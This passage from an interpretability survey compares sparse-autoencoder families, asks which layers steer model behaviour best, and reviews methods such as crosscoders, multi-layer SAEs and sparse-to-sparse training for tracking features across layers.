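### Disagreement between SAE families

The trend in direct damage reverses in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average drop was greatest at layer 1 (1.83) and only 0.11 at layer 30. The two Llama Scope models also recovered more easily. After 96–98% of ablations, the token's rank at the ablated layer stayed within twice its original rank, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. Ablating latents disrupted at least one later layer for 92–100% of the layers tested in the Gemma models, but for only 31–34% in the Llama Scope models.

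No model in the study has SAEs from both Llama Scope and another family, so this contrast could come from the models rather than the SAEs. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, and they also show large differences. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's score by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Results from the two families mostly matched for tokens from code and mathematics but differed for common words such as prepositions.

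The activation function alone does not explain the differences. Across 627 matched pairs of latents, BatchTopK latents mattered more than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents, but JumpReLU latents mattered more than TopK latents when Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. Sparsity clearly affected the TopK results, with an average drop of 0.152 for 25 active latents and 0.036 for 100 in the same model and layer.

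Comparing early-layer results from one published suite with late-layer results from another therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Even within one suite, a change in L0 between layers could produce a fourfold difference in damage. The safest approach is to measure the trend within one family at matched sparsity, then check whether it recurs in a second.

These results are about latents for single tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about abstract features. They suggest that results for abstract latents will also depend on the SAE, because abstract latents are harder to match between SAEs than latents for a single word, and even single-word latents do not behave consistently.

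### Latents that track the input and latents that drive the output

Arad and colleagues measured both roles for 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They applied the logit lens to each decoder direction to list the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token on the list. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

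$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. The last third showed the opposite pattern. In between, from about 50% to 66% of the depth, both scores were low.

Abstract latents should score low, as the middle-layer latents do. A latent for sarcasm, for example, has no particular words that activate it or that it should promote. But a latent with no clear meaning would also score low on both measures, so the low scores could mean either abstraction or noise.

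The output score is more useful for choosing latents to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave averages of 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31. In the paper's own runs without the filter, the averages were 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved them by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports is relative to AxBench's published scores for SAEs. Prompting scored much higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

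The later layer steered better without filtering, but the middle layer, layer 20, steered better with the strictest filter. Layer 20 may therefore have some of the best latents for steering, but fewer of them. Results from two layers of one model are not enough to establish this.

Other work also supports choosing latents by their effects. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled latents at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B by what they caused the model to write, which mostly closed the gap between steering and prompting in how well the text expressed a concept. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found that one anger latent from layer 20 of GPT-2 XL steered better than the full vector it came from. But a wedding vector they built from latents that looked relevant worked notably worse than the original.

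### Which layers steer best

Most layer sweeps use contrast vectors instead of SAE latents. A contrast vector is usually the mean activation over answers that show a behaviour minus the mean over answers that do not. The vector may combine many features, but the sweeps still show at which layer a change to the residual stream has the most effect.

The best layers for steering broad behaviours are often near the middle. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports relative depths of 0.35–0.52 for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 0.63–0.70 for Qwen2.5. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports layer 15 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and layer 29 for the 70-billion-parameter one (depths of roughly 0.47 and 0.36). In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), layers 18 to 20 of a 36-layer model worked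 best for imitating an author's style. The best layers can also vary a lot between concepts. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another.

Steering toward specific words can work much better at later layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to change single-token answers, such as the next day after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Steering at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had no effect, but steering at layer 22 of 26 worked. A nonlinear probe recovered the answers to these sequences at layer 5 with over 90% accuracy, while the logit lens recovered none until layer 18. Across layers, steering worked better where the logit lens was more accurate, even after Billa controlled for depth.

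Image tokens show the opposite pattern in the vision-language model that *Line of Sight* (2025) examines, where changing their activations worked best in early layers. Setting those activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the model's answers, presumably because later layers no longer use them. A change can affect the output only if a later layer still uses the activation, whatever the feature represents.

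### Abstract features or enough layers left to act

Researchers sometimes choose a middle layer for steering because they expect the most abstract representations there. *TrustMI* (2026) gives this as one reason for using a layer at about 40% of the depth. But steering also relies on later layers to turn the changed activations into a changed output, and too many later layers may alter the change. A middle layer could therefore be the best place to steer even if its features were no more abstract than those in other layers.

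A formula based on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates two routes to the output. If steering adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ after layer $\ell$, and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of what all later layers then write, the final activation changes by

$$\alpha\mathbf{v} + \big(R(\alpha) - R(0)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the direct effect on the output, and the right-hand term is the later layers' response, which shrinks to zero as $\ell$ approaches the last layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors near the last layer worked largely through the direct effect. This effect can promote a particular word, but it probably can't make a whole answer more cautious or polite.

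Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested steering towards emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They scaled each steering vector to the length of the activation. Steering worked best at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74, while the best layers for probes ranged from 0.29 to 1. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe did best at layer 27, the last layer, where steering towards joy worked no better than steering in a random direction.

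Their headline figure, a 26-fold difference in steering effect, compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. When only one layer was steered at a time, layer 18 was about seven times as effective as layer 27. The gap between reading and steering is also smaller than the peaks suggest, because the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked.

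Wang and colleagues propose that steering depends both on how readable a concept is and on how many layers remain:

$$\text{effect at } \ell \;\propto\; \max(0,\ \text{accuracy}_\ell - \theta)\times\max(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau).$$

Suppose the last layer is 27, $\theta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0$. If probe accuracy is 0.5 at layer 10, 0.8 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 27, the products are 1.7, 2.8 and 0, so steering should work best at layer 20. With both constants fitted separately to each model, the formula predicted the correct peak layer in Qwen and was off by one layer in Phi-4. For MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. The successes are weak evidence because the formula has two free constants. The failure is also inconclusive, because steering MiniCPM towards joy had no clear effect at several layers, so the location of its peak is uncertain.

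Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that readability does help to predict which layers are good for steering. They measured how far apart examples with and without a behaviour lay along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the greatest separation gave a median of 83% of the best available improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%. The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, so it excluded the early layers, where steering might have failed despite good separation. A well-separated behaviour is also not necessarily abstract.

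Moving a vector between layers is a more direct test. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), a vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Since the vector was the same, the drop must depend on the layer where it was added.

The layer a vector comes from also matters. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took anger vectors from the first layers of GPT-2 XL and added them at layer 20. A vector from just before layer 2 worked much better than one from the embeddings, but neither matched a vector taken from layer 20. The early layers evidently add something useful for steering, but activations there also have much smaller norms, so part of the difference may be due to the strength of the vectors.

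A better experiment would vary both the layer a latent comes from and the layer where its direction is added. With SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of a 26-layer model, a researcher could find latents for the same 50 concepts at each depth and add each latent's direction at each of the three layers. This gives nine combinations per concept, all with the same $\eta$ and with random directions as a control. Directions added at the same layer have the same number of layers left to act on the change. If directions from layer 12 worked best wherever they were added, the features themselves would be the reason. If the results depended only on where the directions were added, the remaining layers would explain them.

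A direction may change its meaning between layers, so the researcher should also repeat the test after learning a linear map from one layer's activations to another's. A clear advantage for layer 12 latents could have causes other than abstraction, so the experiment should include token-level latents from layer 12 that fire about as often as the abstract ones. If the token-level latents steered just as well, abstraction would not explain the advantage.

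## Methods that follow features across several layers

Suppose the SAEs at layers 5 and 12 of a 26-layer model both have a latent for legal disputes. Each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily and learns its own directions, so the two dictionaries alone are not enough to tell whether layer 12 computed the feature or received it from an earlier layer. If only the layer 12 SAE has the latent, the feature may still be present at layer 5, because the SAE there may have missed it. Several methods are designed to link features across layers, and they give different results for how much of what a middle layer represents is new.

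### Matching latents from separate SAEs

Pairing latents from existing SAEs takes the least compute. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the activations of latents in neighbouring layers. They also compared latent directions but found this less useful. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents at each layer were new, and more than half had no successor. In later layers, both figures rose to about 80%.

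These figures probably overstate how much features change between layers, because two SAEs trained on the same layer also differ and the GPT-2 SAEs had very different L0s. In the Pythia-1.4B experiment described earlier, over a third of latents had no match when only the random seed changed. Training a second SAE on the same layer would give a baseline for how many latents look new by chance. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the vanished features were hidden in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They found no sign of this and suggest that the features may have split or merged.

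Matching latents across layers can also show when a feature only appears to become more abstract. One latent for panic persisted through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. Its machine-written description was "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and words for "a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. The descriptions alone would suggest that the feature had become more abstract. Other latents became narrower with depth. One at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in courts, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court. The later latent is narrower but depends more on context, so whether it is more abstract depends on the measure.

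Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents in Gemma 2 2B without running any text through the model. Their method pairs each latent with exactly one in the next layer, minimizing the total squared difference between paired weights. Because activations grow with depth, it first rescales each latent's weights by its activation threshold. They then used a language model to check whether the published descriptions of paired latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first ten layers, but the share rose after that. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity lasted about five layers.

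In GPT-2, by contrast, the later layers matched worst. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor matches in early layers mainly to uneven sparsity, with L0 ranging from 59 to 141 in those layers. But L0 was almost constant from layer 5 to layer 9, so uneven sparsity cannot fully explain them. Early descriptions may also be less reliable, and one-to-one matching cannot represent a feature that splits in two.

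Another test skipped a layer and used the matched latents to approximate its output. This did little harm from layer 10 onward. But reusing the previous layer's reconstruction without matching worked about as well, so the result mostly reflects how little each of these layers changes the residual stream.

### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the residual stream after every layer, so they did not have to match latents between separate SAEs. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, and a latent has the same direction at every layer. For a given token, a latent was usually active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

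To measure this, they divided each latent's activity on a token among the layers. If $z_j(t,\ell)$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the layer's share is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(t,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(t,\ell')}.$$

Suppose a latent fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 10 on another. The variance of its layer is zero for each token, but 16 for the two tokens together. In the real models, a latent's variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. Its variance over all tokens was 54–88% of the variance over all latents, so knowing which latent fired removed only 12–46% of the variance in the layer. By this measure, most latents have no fixed layer.

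Features may still last for more than one layer. A feature's direction may drift, so that a different latent represents it at the next layer. The SAE also kept only 32 latents per activation, so a feature could drop out of the top 32 while remaining in the residual stream. To test for drift, Lawson and colleagues used a tuned lens, a set of linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. Each latent's activity on a single token then spread over more layers, but the overall pattern was similar. The maps are fitted to reproduce the model's predictions rather than to align features, so some drift could remain.

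Reconstruction was about as good as with single-layer SAEs in the smaller Pythia models but worse in some other models. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, even though the Gemma SAE trained for longer.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder takes in a token's activations from several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of latents:

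$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_\ell W^{\mathrm{enc}}_\ell h_\ell + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W^{\mathrm{dec}}_\ell\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}_\ell.$$

A crosscoder latent has one strength per token but a separate direction at every layer, so it can represent a feature that is active on the same tokens across layers even if its direction changes. A multi-layer SAE instead matches features across layers by their direction.

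This version is acausal, because a latent can read from later layers as well as earlier ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) contrasts it with causal versions, which predict later activations from earlier ones. A cross-layer transcoder is a causal version for MLP outputs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this design can separate new features from those carried forward from earlier layers, but training takes more computing resources as the number of features and layers grows.

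In the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers must share a lot of structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. The directions of its latents also drifted considerably from layer to layer, even where the latents remained strong. If other models behave the same way, this drift could explain why the latents of a multi-layer SAE often switch off after one layer.

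They also trained a crosscoder around a single MLP. It computed its latents only from the residual stream before the MLP, but used them to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors revealed three groups: latents present only in the stream before the MLP, those present in both the stream and the output, and those newly computed by the MLP. The new latents often seemed more abstract than their inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest inputs responded to one such word in particular contexts.

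This comes closer than the other methods to showing that a layer creates abstraction. But the evidence comes from informal inspection, and the researchers did not report how the share of such latents changed with depth. Repeating the analysis at every layer would show whether the middle MLPs create more of them than earlier or later MLPs do.

*fmxcoders* measures how many layers drive each latent. It blanks out one layer's activations at a time, records how much the latent changes, and divides the sum of the changes by the largest one. If blanking four of eight layers in turn changes a latent by 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and blanking the others has no effect, the score is 2. Latents in standard crosscoders scored about 2 on average. Latents that relied on very few layers mostly detected surface patterns such as digits, while those that relied on more layers often detected concepts such as US states.

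If eight neighbouring layers carry the same feature, the encoder can detect it from one of them without using the rest, so a low score does not prove that a feature exists in only two layers.

The paper's improved crosscoder makes latents share weight patterns across layers and randomly blanks layers during training. Its latents scored 10 to 30 points higher than those of standard crosscoders on probing tasks, and also outscored single-layer SAEs. A language model rated 3 to 13 times as many of them as coherent. But the blanking pushes latents to use several layers, so their spread across layers is no longer good evidence of how many layers a feature persists through in the model.

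### Training on what an earlier layer does not predict

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the inherited part of an activation before training the SAE. For two chosen layers, $a$ and a later layer $b$, they fit a linear map with an added constant and subtract its prediction:

$$r_b = h_b - (A h_a + \mathbf{c}).$$

The SAE for layer $b$ trains on the leftover $r_b$. To rebuild the full activation, the method adds the SAE's output $\hat{r}_b$ to the prediction from the rebuilt earlier layer:

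$$\hat{h}_b = A\hat{h}_a + \mathbf{c} + \hat{r}_b.$$

The matrix $A$ can rotate and stretch the activation, so a feature that merely changes direction still counts as inherited.

Suppose layer $a$ has two features, "about a film" and "negative in tone", with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each strength is 1 on a random 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, independently of the other. Layer $b$ keeps both features and adds a third, "negative film review", whose strength is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear map from layer $a$ can predict the first two exactly, but its best prediction for the third is $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 - 0.01$.

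| Features present at layer $a$ | Third feature at layer $b$ | Linear prediction | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Both | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The first two features each have a variance of 0.09 and the third 0.0099, for a total of 0.1899. The leftover has a variance of 0.0081, so about 96% of the layer's variance is inherited and 4% is new, although one of its three features is new. Measured by variance, a middle layer can look almost entirely inherited even if it has computed many rare and abstract features.

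Subtracting the prediction can also change what a latent means. If each of the first two features appeared on half the tokens, the leftover would be 0.25 when both or neither appeared and −0.25 when only one did. An SAE would then learn a latent for "both or neither", not for negative film reviews. The method should work better for rare features, as in the table.

"New" also has a narrow meaning here, because the map's only input is the same token's earlier activation. Information that attention brings from another token counts as new at this position, even if the model had already computed it.

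In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the linear maps explained much of the variance in later layers, and in Gemma the share fell as the layers got further apart. Massive activations could inflate these figures, because they dominate a single direction, and a map that predicted only that direction could still explain much of the variance. Leaving that direction out would give a better estimate of how much of the remaining content carries over from earlier layers.

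The resulting SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance in Pythia, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs, but often preserved the model's behaviour better. In Gemma, replacing all the chosen layers at once raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better on this test when few latents were active. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better at removing a misleading cue without damaging the useful signal. Poduval and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for every purpose.

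### Training backward from the output

Sparse-to-sparse learning trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) describes training in two phases. In the first phase, the latents at each layer learn to predict the next layer's activation, with 64 latents active. In the second, only 32 are active, and training starts at the output, where the latents learn to reproduce the model's predictions.

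Training then moves back one layer at a time. At each layer, the method decodes the latents into a predicted activation for the next layer, encodes that prediction with the next layer's frozen encoder, and compares the resulting latents with those from the real activation.

To see how latents connect, the researchers took the dot product of each latent's decoder direction with every encoder direction at the next layer. On average across eight models, the five strongest links accounted for 54% of a latent's total link weight. The figure was 20–24% for ordinary SAEs and 33–39% for crosscoders. But the training objective rewards links between neighbouring layers, so strong links alone do not show that the original model passes features between layers this neatly.

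As a control, copying the activation unchanged to the next layer predicted that layer's pre-selection latent scores with an $R^2$ of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the full method. Some of the apparent correspondence therefore comes from the residual stream changing slowly between layers. A second control, a direct map between the two sets of latents, put 77% of the link weight on the top five links but had an $R^2$ of only 0.31, so concentrated links do not guarantee accurate predictions.

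The trained latents can form chains. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, a latent for praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, with the strongest link having 31%, 29% and 27% of the weight at the three steps. Another chain began with a latent for speech, which split into one for what was said and one for who said it. A latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. In a small test of 50 latents, a language model judged 72% of the strongest successors to represent the same concept, compared with 2% of random pairs.

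The praise feature spans several layers, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. It may first become clear in one layer, be strongest in another and have the most effect in a third.

### Choosing a layer for each token

ScopeSAE, whose latents an earlier section discussed, trains one SAE on one layer's activation per token. Zeng and colleagues choose the layer by computing

$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_\ell.$$

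This score estimates how much the log probability of the correct next token would fall if the activation at layer $\ell$ were set to zero. The method uses the activation from the layer with the highest score.

The researchers standardise each token's scores across layers to correct for gradients being larger at some depths. But they subtract the same mean from all of a token's scores and divide them by the same positive number, so the same layer still scores highest. If scores tend to be larger at some depths, the method will still favour those layers.

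Writing the reconstructions back into the model lowered its loss by 0.20 when 64 latents were active, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. However, choosing the layer requires the correct next token, which could contribute to the gain even though the SAE never receives that token. Repeating the test with the layer chosen using the model's most likely token instead would help separate the two explanations.

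The same feature could matter most at layer 4 in one sentence and at layer 10 in another, so the layer chosen for a feature can depend on the input.

### When one layer is enough

The table compares the methods' costs and main risks. "Separate SAEs" means one ordinary SAE for each layer covered.

| Method | Training cost | Main risk | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | None if the SAEs exist | Differences between SAEs look like new features | Checking a few latents |
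| One SAE for all layers | About the same as separate SAEs | Drifting features change latents | Following a fixed direction |
| Crosscoder | About twice that of separate SAEs for the same loss | Latents depend on only one or two layers | A compact list of features across layers |
| SAEs on leftovers | Separate SAEs plus the linear maps | Subtraction changes what latents mean | Finding what changed between two layers |
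| Sparse-to-sparse | About 1.5 times that of ordinary SAEs | Training creates some of the links | Following features step by step |
| ScopeSAE | One SAE, plus a backward pass through the model for every token | The layer choice depends on the next token | Studying what influences a prediction |

A single-layer SAE is enough to show whether some middle-layer latents respond to abstract concepts. It is also enough for monitoring or steering with an already validated latent, because neither use depends on the layer where the feature first appears. Supporting a claim that the middle layers create abstract features requires comparing them with at least one earlier layer.

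That comparison does not always require a new SAE. Suppose a latent at layer 12 has encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$, and a linear map predicts layer 12 from layer 5. Leaving out the encoder's bias, the latent's score splits into

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot h_{12} = \mathbf{w}\cdot(Ah_5 + \mathbf{c}) + \mathbf{w}\cdot r_{12}.$$

The first part is inherited and the second is new in the narrow sense above. It is best to compare them on held-out tokens where the latent fires, because a rare latent's average over all tokens mostly reflects text where it is inactive. If the inherited part alone is usually enough to activate the latent, layer 12 probably did not create the feature.

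A single map gives this split for every latent at layer 12. A researcher could then test whether latents with a large new part are more likely than inherited ones to keep responding when the wording changes. Repeating the comparison over an equally wide gap later in the model, such as layers 12 to 19, would show whether the middle layers add more abstract features than the later ones.
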